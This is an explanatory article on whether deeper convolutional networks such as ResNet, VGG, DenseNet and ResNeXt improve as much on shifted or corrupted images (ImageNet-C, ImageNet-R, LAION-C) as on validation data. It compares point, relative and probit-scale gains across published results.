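# Do deeper convolutional networks improve as much under distribution shift as on validation data?

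## Network depth, the two errors and what "as much" means

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes new features from the previous layer's output. The number of layers is the network's depth. Deeper networks brought much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, and researchers usually measure that progress by the error on held-out images from the same source as the training images. In practice, networks also have to classify images that differ from the training images, such as photographs from a new camera, tissue slides from another hospital, or pictures blurred by fog. The error on held-out images does not show whether extra layers lower the error on these other images by as much.

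In most experiments, extra depth lowers error on both the validation data and the new data. How closely the two gains match depends on how the new images differ from the training images and on how the gains are measured. The same results can show a larger gain on the new data in percentage points but a smaller one as a proportion of the shallower network's error.

### Layers, width and shortcuts

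An ordinary neural network layer treats its input as one long list of numbers, so a 32 by 32 colour image becomes a list of 3,072 and loses its spatial structure (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025, *Lecture 5* of a Stanford course). A convolutional layer keeps that structure. It slides a small window of learned weights, called a filter and often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results, which produces a map of how strongly each place matches the filter. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps, or channels, and the number of channels is its width. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Early layers tend to detect edges, and later ones shapes and whole objects.

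Stacking more of these layers did not work well at first. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. An 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the validation images and a 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also had the higher error on the training images, so overfitting (learning the training images too closely) could not be the cause. In principle, a 34-layer network can match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the remaining layers pass their input on unchanged, but the training procedure did not find that solution.

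Their remedy was a shortcut connection. In a plain network a block of two or three layers has to produce its whole output from scratch. In a residual network, or ResNet, the block computes only a change F(x) to its input x, and the network adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. Adding the input back needs no extra parameters. With shortcuts, the order reversed, and the 34-layer network had a lower error (25.03%) than the 18-layer one (27.88%). He and colleagues then trained deeper networks, with the results below. Top-1 error counts an image as wrong if the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error only if the right class is missing from its first five.

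| Network | Layers per block | Billion multiply-adds | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 2 | 3.6 | 24.52% | 7.46% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 3.8 | 22.85% | 6.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 3 | 7.6 | 21.75% | 6.05% |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | 11.3 | 21.43% | 5.71% |

The improvement from adding layers shrinks quickly. Going from 50 to 101 layers lowers the top-1 error by 1.10 percentage points, and going from 101 to 152 lowers it by 0.32.

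### When more layers raise the error

Adding layers does not always help, even on data like the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, He et al. found that test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110, then rose to 7.93% at 1,202. The largest network's training error was under 0.1%. They attributed the increase in test error to overfitting, since this network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 training images.

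Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, found the upturn much earlier. They trained ResNets of 10 to 100 layers at several fixed widths, using 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and a squared-error loss. With 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first stage, test loss fell and then rose as they added layers. With 8 channels it only levelled off, but those networks had not yet reached zero training loss. They concluded that depth starts to hurt once a network fits its training data completely, and argued that earlier studies had missed this because their networks did not fit the training data completely.

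A more recent sweep doesn't fit that account well. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) trained six ResNets on CIFAR-10 and reported each network's training error and the gap between its test and training error. The gap shrank from 7.5 points at 20 layers to 5.8 at 110. Adding each network's training error to its gap gives the test error in the right-hand column.

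| Depth | Test error, He and colleagues | Training error, Li and Xu | Test error, Li and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.75% | 0.16% | 7.7% |
| 32 | 7.51% | 0.03% | 7.0% |
| 44 | 7.17% | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| 56 | 6.97% | 0.00% | 6.4% |
| 74 | – | 0.00% | 6.2% |
| 110 | 6.43% | 0.00% | 5.8% |

From 56 layers on, the networks make essentially no training errors, and test error still falls. So fitting the training images does not by itself bring the upturn. (Zero training error is a slightly weaker condition than zero training loss, because a network can choose the right class without being certain of it.)

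Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Nichani and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and their main curves show loss, which can rise while the error rate stays the same. Their networks were also wider in the later stages. The standard CIFAR-10 ResNets have three stages with 16, 32 and 64 channels, while the widest networks in the U-shaped curves have four stages that go from 64 to 512 channels. A narrower network needs more layers before it has excess capacity, so the turning point for the standard design may lie beyond 110 layers, which is consistent with the 1,202-layer result.

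Test loss also depends on where new blocks are added. Beyond 34 layers, Nichani and colleagues put every new block into the third of four stages, while the standard design spreads new blocks evenly. In a direct comparison, they found that adding blocks to the third stage gave a worse test loss than adding them to the first. Placement cannot be the full explanation, though, because ResNet-101 differs from ResNet-50 only by 17 more blocks in its third stage, and it does better on the far larger ImageNet.

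Nichani and colleagues also offer a simplified model in which one can see why a middling depth might be best. They take a convolutional network with no nonlinear steps and let its width go to infinity. Training then amounts to linear regression with a similarity measure between two images x and x′,

K(x, x′) = xᵀ Θ_D x′

where the matrix Θ_D depends only on the depth D and the architecture. For shallow networks that average each channel before classifying, the leading part of Θ_D averages over much of the image. At very great depth (with zeros padding the image edges) Θ_D becomes diagonal, which means that the measure compares images pixel by pixel and leaves out any relation between neighbouring pixels. Somewhere in between, it pools nearby pixels at a useful scale. On handwritten zeros and ones, test loss was lowest at about the depth where Θ_D lined up best with the true predictor.

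Nichani and colleagues did not test shifted data, but the best depth in the model depends on the statistics of the images. The depth with the lowest error on one source of images may therefore not have the lowest error on another.

### Nominal and effective depth

Most of the signal in a ResNet passes through fewer layers than the number in the network's name. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) shows this by expanding the shortcut formula. At each block the signal can go through the layers or around them, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ routes from input to output. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the routes go through between 19 and 35 blocks. During training, the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, weakens roughly exponentially with every block it crosses, and most of it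 arrives along routes 10 to 34 layers long. Deleting a single block from a trained ResNet barely changed its error in most cases, whereas deleting any one layer from VGG, a plain network without shortcuts, reduced its accuracy to chance.

Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, distinguish nominal depth, the number of layers with weights along the longest route through a network, from effective depth, the average length of all routes. A plain block of two layers has an effective depth of 2, and adding a shortcut reduces it to (2 + 0)/2 = 1. For a whole ResNet, they approximate the average by the midpoint between the lengths of the shortest and longest routes, which gives 18 for ResNet-34 and 26 for ResNet-50. VGG-19 has no shortcuts, so its effective depth stays at 19, slightly more than ResNet-34's.

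It is unclear whether effective depth predicts accuracy better than layer count does. Across Fischer and Pitts's eight networks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with effective depth and 0.94 with layer count, and they say that so few models cannot separate the two. Their networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10, 69% to 76%, are also far below the 91% and more that He and colleagues reached a decade earlier. The distinction still helps show why comparing layer counts across network families can mislead. Adding 16 layers to a plain network lengthens every route through it by 16 layers, while going from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50, which also adds 16 layers, lengthens the average route by about 8.

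### Four kinds of shift

Researchers call data in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) defines a model's ID performance as its performance on a held-out test set from D, the distribution its training samples came from, and its OOD performance as its performance on samples from another distribution, D′. Validation error is an ID error. The difference between D and D′ is the distribution shift, which can take quite different forms.

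The simplest way to create a distribution shift is to alter existing images. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of perturbation, such as fog and random noise, to the CIFAR-10 test set. The objects and labels stay the same, so any extra error comes from the change in the image.

Other test sets consist of newly collected images of the same classes. Sometimes researchers repeat the original collection procedure as closely as they can, so the shift comes from small, unintended differences, and sometimes they use a clearly different source. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) train models on animal photographs from some automatic wildlife cameras and test them on photographs from others, which differ in angle, lighting and background. They also train models on tissue slides from some hospitals and test them on slides from others.

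A shift can also leave the groups in the data as they are and change only their proportions. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture,

P = Σ q_d P_d

in which P_d is the distribution of group d and q_d is that group's share. Every group in the test data also occurs in training, but the shares differ. Because one rarely knows the future shares, researchers often report the error on the group that a model handles worst. The average can hide a lot here. One model in WILDS that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. If most of the data comes from the larger group, a deeper network can lower the average error without getting any better on the smaller one.

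New classes are the most drastic case. A network trained to tell dogs from cats has no output for "horse", so its error on horses is meaningless. Researchers instead keep the trained layers and fit a new classifier on top, such as a linear probe. The error of this classifier measures how useful the network's features are for the new task.

These categories overlap; the satellite task, for example, combines new years with changed shares of each region. They are still worth separating because robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models handled corrupted images but not a change of dataset.

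### Three ways to count a gain

Suppose a deeper network lowers ID error from 10% to 8% and OOD error from 50% to 46% (invented numbers). Whether OOD performance improved "as much" depends on how we measure improvement.

| Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Error before and after | 10% → 8% | 50% → 46% |
| Point gain | 2 points | 4 points |
| Relative gain | 20% | 8% |
| Gain on the probit scale | 0.12 | 0.10 |

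The point gain is the shallower network's error minus the deeper network's. The deeper network makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 ID images and 40 fewer per 1,000 OOD images, so by this measure it improves twice as much on OOD data. But the shallower network's error was also five times as high on OOD data, which left more room to improve.

Relative gain is the drop in error divided by the starting error. The deeper network removed one in five of the ID mistakes but only about one in twelve of the OOD mistakes. The absolute gap between the two errors narrowed from 40 points to 38, while their ratio grew from 5 to 5.75. Relative gain also has a weakness, because some OOD images may be so degraded or badly labelled that no network could get them right, and these images lower the OOD gain at any depth.

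The probit scale, a compromise borrowed from statistics, replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28, and the scale stretches without limit near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 54% equals 0.10 on this scale and a rise from 94% to 98% equals 0.50, which reflects how much harder the last few points usually are to gain. In the invented example, the ID gain is slightly larger on this scale.

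Miller and colleagues use the probit scale because ID and OOD accuracy across many models lie much closer to a straight line on it. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) measures the improvement for CIFAR-10 models. A straight line explains 98.1% of the variation with raw accuracies, 99.6% on the probit scale and 99.8% on the closely related logit scale, log(a/(1 − a)).

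### What else changes with depth

Very few published comparisons change only depth. For example, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 blocks, but ResNet-50 replaces each pair of 3-by-3 layers with a single 3-by-3 layer between two layers of 1-by-1 filters, which mix channels but not neighbouring pixels. Its last stage also outputs 2,048 channels instead of 512. A difference in OOD error between the two networks could therefore come from the block type, the number of channels or the number of 3-by-3 layers. Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 is cleaner because the block type and the width of each stage stay the same, but the number of parameters and the amount of computation still grow.

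To separate depth from parameter count, Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network*, made all layers after the first share one set of weights, so that another layer added neither parameters nor channels. Error on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house-number photographs fell as they added layers, except for a rise in CIFAR-10 test error at eight layers, which they attributed mainly to overfitting. When they varied the number of channels and held layers and parameters fixed, performance hardly changed. This is decent evidence that depth itself helps, though only for small networks and only on ID data.

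The training recipe can affect test error as much as depth does. Li and Xu trained the same ResNet-20 design on the same dataset as He and colleagues, but they trained for longer and penalised large weights more strongly. The two teams' test errors differ by about 1.1 points, which is as large as the gain He and colleagues got from going from 32 layers to 110. Differences between a shallow network from one team and a deep one from another may therefore mostly reflect the training recipes.

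Error also varies by chance between training runs of the same network. He and colleagues trained ResNet-110 five times and got a mean error of 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The 6.43% in the table above is the best of the five. A difference of 0.1 points between two single runs, such as the one between 44 and 56 layers in Li and Xu's sweep, is therefore very weak evidence that one depth is better than the other.

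## Corrupted photographs: deeper VGG and ResNet models

Corrupted copies of existing test photographs are a good first test of how extra layers affect performance under distribution shift, because only the image quality changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard dataset of this kind, ImageNet-C, and used it to test two pairs of networks that differ in depth. The deeper network in each pair reduced error by about as many percentage points on corrupted images as on clean ones, but as a share of the shallower network's error, the reduction was less than half as large on corrupted images.

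### ImageNet-C and its two scores

ImageNet-C contains the ImageNet validation photographs under 15 kinds of corruption. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each kind comes in five severities, from barely noticeable to nearly unrecognisable, making 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the test is meant to measure how well networks classify images with corruptions that were not in their training data.

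Some corruptions do far more damage than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the error of AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. The corruption error of a network f on corruption c is

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

where E_s,c is the top-1 error at severity s and the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

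A network can lower its mCE just by getting better at classifying images in general. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the error on clean images first:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The average of these 15 values is the relative mCE. It measures how much accuracy a network loses when the images are corrupted, compared with how much AlexNet loses.

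For example, AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of the foggy images, averaged over severities, and ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66 on fog. ResNet-50 therefore misclassifies 0.66 × 81.9 = 54.1% of the foggy images, which is 30.2 points above its clean error of 23.9%. Fog raises AlexNet's error by 38.4 points, from 43.5% to 81.9%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is the ratio of the two increases, 30.2 / 38.4, or 79%.

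### The two depth pairs

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The VGG pair is the cleaner comparison of depth. VGG-19 has eight more 3-by-3 layers than VGG-11, and each stage has the same width in both models. The two ResNets differ in block type and number of channels as well as depth. Each has sixteen 3-by-3 layers, and the 32 additional layers in ResNet-50 are all 1-by-1.

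In both pairs the deeper network has a lower mCE, while the relative mCE hardly changes. But mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's error, so its fall of 8.0 between the two ResNets isn't comparable with the 6.3-point fall in clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't report the plain error averaged over all corruptions, but it can be calculated because they give AlexNet's error on each one. Multiplying ResNet-18's corruption error by AlexNet's plain error gives 0.91 × 82.6 = 75.2% for glass blur and 0.69 × 56.5 = 39.0% for brightness. The average over all 15 corruptions is 66.9%. The next table gives the same calculation for all four networks, with the three ways of counting a gain.

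| Measure | VGG-11 to VGG-19, clean | VGG-11 to VGG-19, corrupted | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 31.0% → 27.6% | 73.8% → 70.2% | 30.2% → 23.9% | 66.9% → 61.0% |
| Point gain | 3.4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Relative gain | 11% | 5% | 21% | 9% |
| Gain on the probit scale | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Directly measured accuracies confirm the ResNet figures. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports plain ImageNet-C accuracies of 32.9% for ResNet-18 and 39.2% for ResNet-50, with the same mCEs as above. Error therefore falls from 67.1% to 60.8%, a gain of 6.3 points, the same as on clean images. The calculated gain is slightly smaller because Hendrycks and Dietterich round the individual corruption errors to whole numbers, which average 84.5 and 76.9 instead of 84.7 and 76.7. Using the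 measured accuracies, the relative gain is still 9%, and the probit gain is 0.17.

### Why mCE improved and relative mCE did not

Hendrycks and Dietterich report that newer architectures have steadily become better at classifying corrupted images, but also that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". These statements are compatible. If a deeper network's error fell by 6.3 points on clean images and on every corruption, its mCE would fall by about 8.1, but its relative mCE would stay the same, because relative mCE subtracts clean error from corrupted error. The actual results are close to this: from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 8.0 and relative mCE rose by 1.1. The deeper network makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but corruption still raises its error by about as many points.

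A flat relative mCE is therefore not evidence that the extra layers failed to help. A network that gave the same answer to every image would get a perfect relative mCE of zero, since corruption could not make it any worse. AlexNet has the lowest relative mCE in the first table but makes the most mistakes on corrupted images, misclassifying 78.9% of them on average.

The small rise for ResNet-50 comes from how relative mCE weights the corruptions. Measured directly, the gap between corrupted and clean error is 36.9 points for both ResNets. But relative mCE divides each corruption's gap by AlexNet's, which is 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise. A point of error on brightness therefore counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise. JPEG compression and elastic stretching also count heavily, and on both, ResNet-50's error fell by less than its clean error did.

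Batch normalisation changes a VGG network without adding depth. It rescales the values in each channel to a standard range during training. Adding it to VGG-19 lowered the clean error by 1.8 points and the corrupted error by about 5.7, from 70.2% to 64.5% by the same calculation. The eight extra layers had lowered the corrupted error by less, 3.6 points.

At test time, batch normalisation normally uses averages stored during training, and corruption makes these inaccurate. When *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* re-estimated them from corrupted images, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 41.8%, higher than an unadjusted ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 48.7%, which slightly widened its lead over ResNet-18, to 6.9 points. The method needs some corrupted images in advance, so this is an easier problem than the original test.

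### Gains by type of corruption

The gain varies widely around its average from one corruption to another. The figures below again come from multiplying corruption errors by AlexNet's errors. Because the corruption errors are rounded to whole numbers, each gain could be off by up to 0.9 points.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 error | ResNet-50 error | ResNet point gain | VGG point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
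| Gaussian noise | 77.1% | 70.9% | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 78.7% | 73.3% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Impulse noise | 84.0% | 76.6% | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Defocus blur | 68.9% | 61.5% | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Glass blur | 75.2% | 73.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 68.4% | 61.3% | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Zoom blur | 71.0% | 63.8% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Snow | 74.6% | 67.6% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Frost | 69.5% | 62.0% | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Fog | 63.9% | 54.1% | 9.8 | 7.4 |
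| Brightness | 39.0% | 32.2% | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Contrast | 66.5% | 60.6% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Elastic stretching | 58.1% | 54.9% | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Pixelation | 57.4% | 55.3% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| JPEG compression | 51.6% | 46.7% | 4.9 | 3.6 |

In both pairs, the deeper network gained most on fog. The ResNet gain there was 9.8 points, well above the 6.3 on clean images. Neither pair improved much on glass blur or elastic stretching. The ResNets also gained little on pixelation, although the VGG networks gained about as much there as on clean images. On the other three blurs, the ResNets gained about 7 points and the VGG networks at most 2.5.

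Glass blur and elastic stretching move small details within the image, while fog mostly lays a smooth pattern over it. Perhaps extra layers help more when the local arrangement of pixels stays intact, though Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test this. The type of network also seems to matter, since the VGG and ResNet pairs differ on blur. In relative terms, the ResNet gains on corrupted images are all smaller than the 21% gain on clean images. The largest are 17% for brightness and 15% for fog.

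Improvement with depth did keep pace proportionally when the changes to the photographs were much milder. For a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which it slides, rotates, brightens or changes in some other small way. They then counted how often a network's first guess changed from one frame to the next (for noise, from the clean image to a noisy one). As a percentage of AlexNet's rate, the average rate of change fell from 74.9% for the shallower VGG network to 66.9% for the deeper one, and from 72.8% to 58.0% for the ResNets. These are relative falls of 11% and 20%, almost the same as the relative falls in clean error. However, they measure stability rather than accuracy, and a network can give the same wrong answer for every frame.

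### Larger DenseNet and ResNeXt models

In two other families, DenseNet and ResNeXt, the larger model improved much more on corrupted images. DenseNet extends the idea of shortcuts by passing each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. ResNeXt splits the middle layer of each ResNet block into parallel groups of channels.

| Change | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
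| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 | 25.6% → 22.9% | 73.4 → 66.4 | 92.8 → 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 | 22.9% → 21.0% | 68.2 → 62.2 | 88.6 → 80.1 |

In models with both figures, plain error on ImageNet-C is about 0.79 times the mCE. By that ratio, DenseNet's error on corrupted images fell by about 5.5 points and ResNeXt's by about 4.7, more than twice their gains on clean images (2.7 and 1.9 points). The relative gains are nearly equal. DenseNet's error fell by 11% on clean images and 10% on corrupted ones, and ResNeXt's fell by 8% and 9%. Judging by these two families alone, depth seems to help at least as much under corruption as on clean data.

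However, the models differed in more than depth. Each layer of DenseNet-161 adds 48 channels, compared with 32 in DenseNet-121. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't give the width of their "giant" ResNeXt-101, but in a common version of the model each of the 32 groups has eight channels, compared with four in ResNeXt-50. They credit the gains to "more representations, more redundancy, and more capacity", and expect further gains from combining depth, width and denser connections.

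In their survey *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023) cite the same two comparisons as evidence that deeper networks are more robust, but the experiments don't support a claim that strong. They note that they found no other studies of non-adversarial shifts to support it, and cite a study of adversarial images (ones altered deliberately to fool a network) as further support.

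The ResNeXt result also depends on which trained model one uses. The ResNeXt-101 in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* has an mCE of 66.7, not 62.2. Comparing it with Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNeXt-50 would remove most of the improvement, although the two models may have been trained differently.

Block design mattered at least as much as the number of layers. ResNeXt-50 has the same nominal depth as ResNet-50, but its mCE was 68.2, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. That difference is slightly larger than the one between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 also had a lower mCE than ResNet-50, even though its clean error was 1.7 points higher.

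### Training recipes and more recent tests

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 standard architectures with the same data augmentation and number of passes through ImageNet to remove differences in training. In most families, including ResNets from 18 to 152 layers, larger networks did better on both ImageNet-C and clean images. Some lightweight families did not follow this pattern consistently. Width also contributes to network size, and a 101-layer Wide ResNet, whose 3-by-3 layers have twice the usual number of channels, ranked above ResNet-152 on both clean and corrupted images.

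Tang and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of depth. They trained three large networks, cut smaller networks out of them, and varied the depth of the smaller networks while keeping kernel size, input size and the other design choices fixed. A deeper last stage improved resistance to adversarial images, but they describe the effect of whole-network depth as "ambiguous". Their plotted depth results concern adversarial attacks, so they don't show the effect of depth alone under fog or blur.

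Changing the training method can produce a good part of the accuracy gain on corrupted images that comes with a deeper ResNet. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) starts from a ResNet-18 with 32.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the same as in the earlier measurements. Eight runs with its training method and no extra layers reached between 34.2% and 37.6%, with an average of 35.4%. The average gain was 2.5 points, compared with the 6.3-point difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Clean accuracy fell by a little under one point, whereas the deeper ResNet improves accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

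Those runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their clean accuracy varied by 0.3 points, and their ImageNet-C accuracy by 3.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. If ordinary ResNets vary as much, the 6.3-point gain is far too large to be chance, but one pair of networks isn't enough to tell whether the true gain on corrupted images is slightly larger or smaller than the gain on clean images.

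In tests outside ImageNet, robustness also seems to depend on the type of network and corruption. *From Code to Field* (2025) compares ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which share a block design, on corrupted photographs of mango leaves. The two were similarly robust overall, but ResNet-50 was notably more sensitive to blur and some digital corruptions. A different architecture, LCNN, had the lowest mCE of the five networks tested. On handwritten Tamil characters, *uTHCD-C* (2026) finds that networks with similar clean accuracy differ sharply under Gaussian noise. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, was 97.81% accurate under fairly strong noise, compared with 97.82% on clean images.

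ImageNet-C is no longer much of a test for the strongest current models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that networks trained on huge collections of web images have already seen plenty of blur, noise and compression. These corruptions are therefore no longer OOD for them, and scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures or covering it with patches of other images. The best model classified 67.5% of these images correctly, compared with 55.2% for the best human participant.

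Older convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet do poorly on LAION-C, and more layers don't reliably help. DenseNet-201 and DenseNet-161 both have a clean accuracy of 77.3%, and they scored 19.2% and 20.0% on LAION-C, a difference well below the 3 points that Li and colleagues treat as significant. DenseNet-201 has 40 more layers but fewer channels per layer, so its smaller width may have offset any benefit from its depth. A 50-layer Wide ResNet with a newer training recipe scored 24.0%, and a 101-layer Wide ResNet with an older recipe scored 21.4%. The 50-layer model was also 2.7 points more accurate on clean images.

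## Drawings and clothing photographs: ResNet-50 and larger networks

Between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, error fell by about as many points on corrupted photographs as on clean ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports mixed results between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. On drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, error fell by almost five times as many points as on ordinary photographs. On clothing photographs, it fell by slightly fewer points under shift than without it.

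### Renditions of ImageNet objects

ImageNet's labellers had instructions to collect only photographs. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroideries, origami figures, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid annotators to pick out the images that showed the class, and had graduate students check the result. The in-distribution comparison uses ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

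| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 7.9% → 6.8% | 63.9% → 58.7% |
| Point gain | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Relative gain | 14% | 8% |
| Gain on the probit scale | 0.08 | 0.14 |

ResNet-152 classifies about 1,560 more of ImageNet-R's 30,000 renditions correctly than ResNet-50 does, a difference far too large to come from the choice of test images. The proportional reduction in errors is still larger on ordinary photographs, where ResNet-50 makes few mistakes, but the gain on the probit scale is larger on ImageNet-R.

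Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 is one of the cleaner ways to test the effect of depth, and results for intermediate and related networks also help separate it from the effect of width.

| Network | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.1% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt-50, 4 channels per group | 7.1% | 62.3% |
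| ResNeXt-101, 4 channels per group | 6.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, 8 channels per group | 6.2% | 57.5% |

The narrower ResNeXt-101 has more layers than ResNeXt-50 but no wider groups. Its error was 0.3 points lower on ordinary photographs and 4.3 points lower on ImageNet-R, and here even the relative gain was larger on ImageNet-R (7% against 4%). Doubling the channels per group then lowered error by 0.6 points on the photographs and 0.5 on ImageNet-R. So depth seems to have helped mostly on ImageNet-R, and width about equally on both. But the 0.3-point difference is only about 30 photographs, and the networks may not have been trained the same way.

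Lowering ID error by other means did not help as much on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's error on ordinary photographs to 7.0% in two separate ways. One was to train it first on ImageNet-21K, a collection about ten times larger, and the other was to add an attention module, which helps a network relate distant parts of an image. Both versions were slightly better than ResNet-101 on ordinary photographs, but their ImageNet-R errors were 62.8% and 63.2%, compared with 60.7% for ResNet-101. ResNet-101's lower ID error therefore does not fully explain its advantage on renditions.

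Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its training images, helped more than extra layers. Hendrycks and colleagues combined two augmentation methods and lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points, to 53.2%. This was about twice the gain from ResNet-152, while error on ordinary photographs stayed at 8.0%. One method, AugMix, chains simple edits such as shifts and reduced colour levels. The other, DeepAugment, passes images through a second network while altering its weights and signals.

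### Corrupted photographs from ResNet-50 to ResNet-500

The extra layers also reduced error by more percentage points on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. ResNet-152 has a clean error of 21.7% and an mCE of 69.3, compared with 23.9% and 76.7 for ResNet-50. Multiplying the corruption errors by AlexNet's errors, as before, gives an average corrupted error of 55.0% for ResNet-152 and 61.0% for ResNet-50. Error is therefore 6.0 points lower on corrupted images and 2.2 points lower on clean ones, though the relative reductions are nearly equal, at 10% and 9%.

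The pattern across corruptions also differs from the one between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. ResNet-152 improves on ResNet-50 by only 3.3 points on fog, where ResNet-50 had gained most over ResNet-18. It improves by 6.6 points on glass blur and nearly 6 on pixelation and elastic stretching, where ResNet-50 had gained least. This counts against the idea that extra layers help mainly when the local arrangement of pixels stays intact. One possible reason is that ResNet-152 has 34 more layers of 3-by-3 filters than ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 has the same number as ResNet-18. But VGG-19's extra 3-by-3 layers hardly helped on glass blur or elastic stretching, so this can't be the whole explanation.

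With separate training code, Hendrycks and colleagues went up to 500 layers:

| Network | mCE |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-500 | 68.5 |

Each step roughly triples the depth, and the second lowers mCE by 5.5, almost as much as the first (6.6). But on clean ImageNet photographs, He and colleagues found that the gains were already small between 101 and 152 layers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give clean errors for these three networks, so we can't tell how much of the fall in mCE goes beyond the ID gain. The new ResNet-50 also scores 3.9 worse than the usual one, so these scores aren't comparable with those above.

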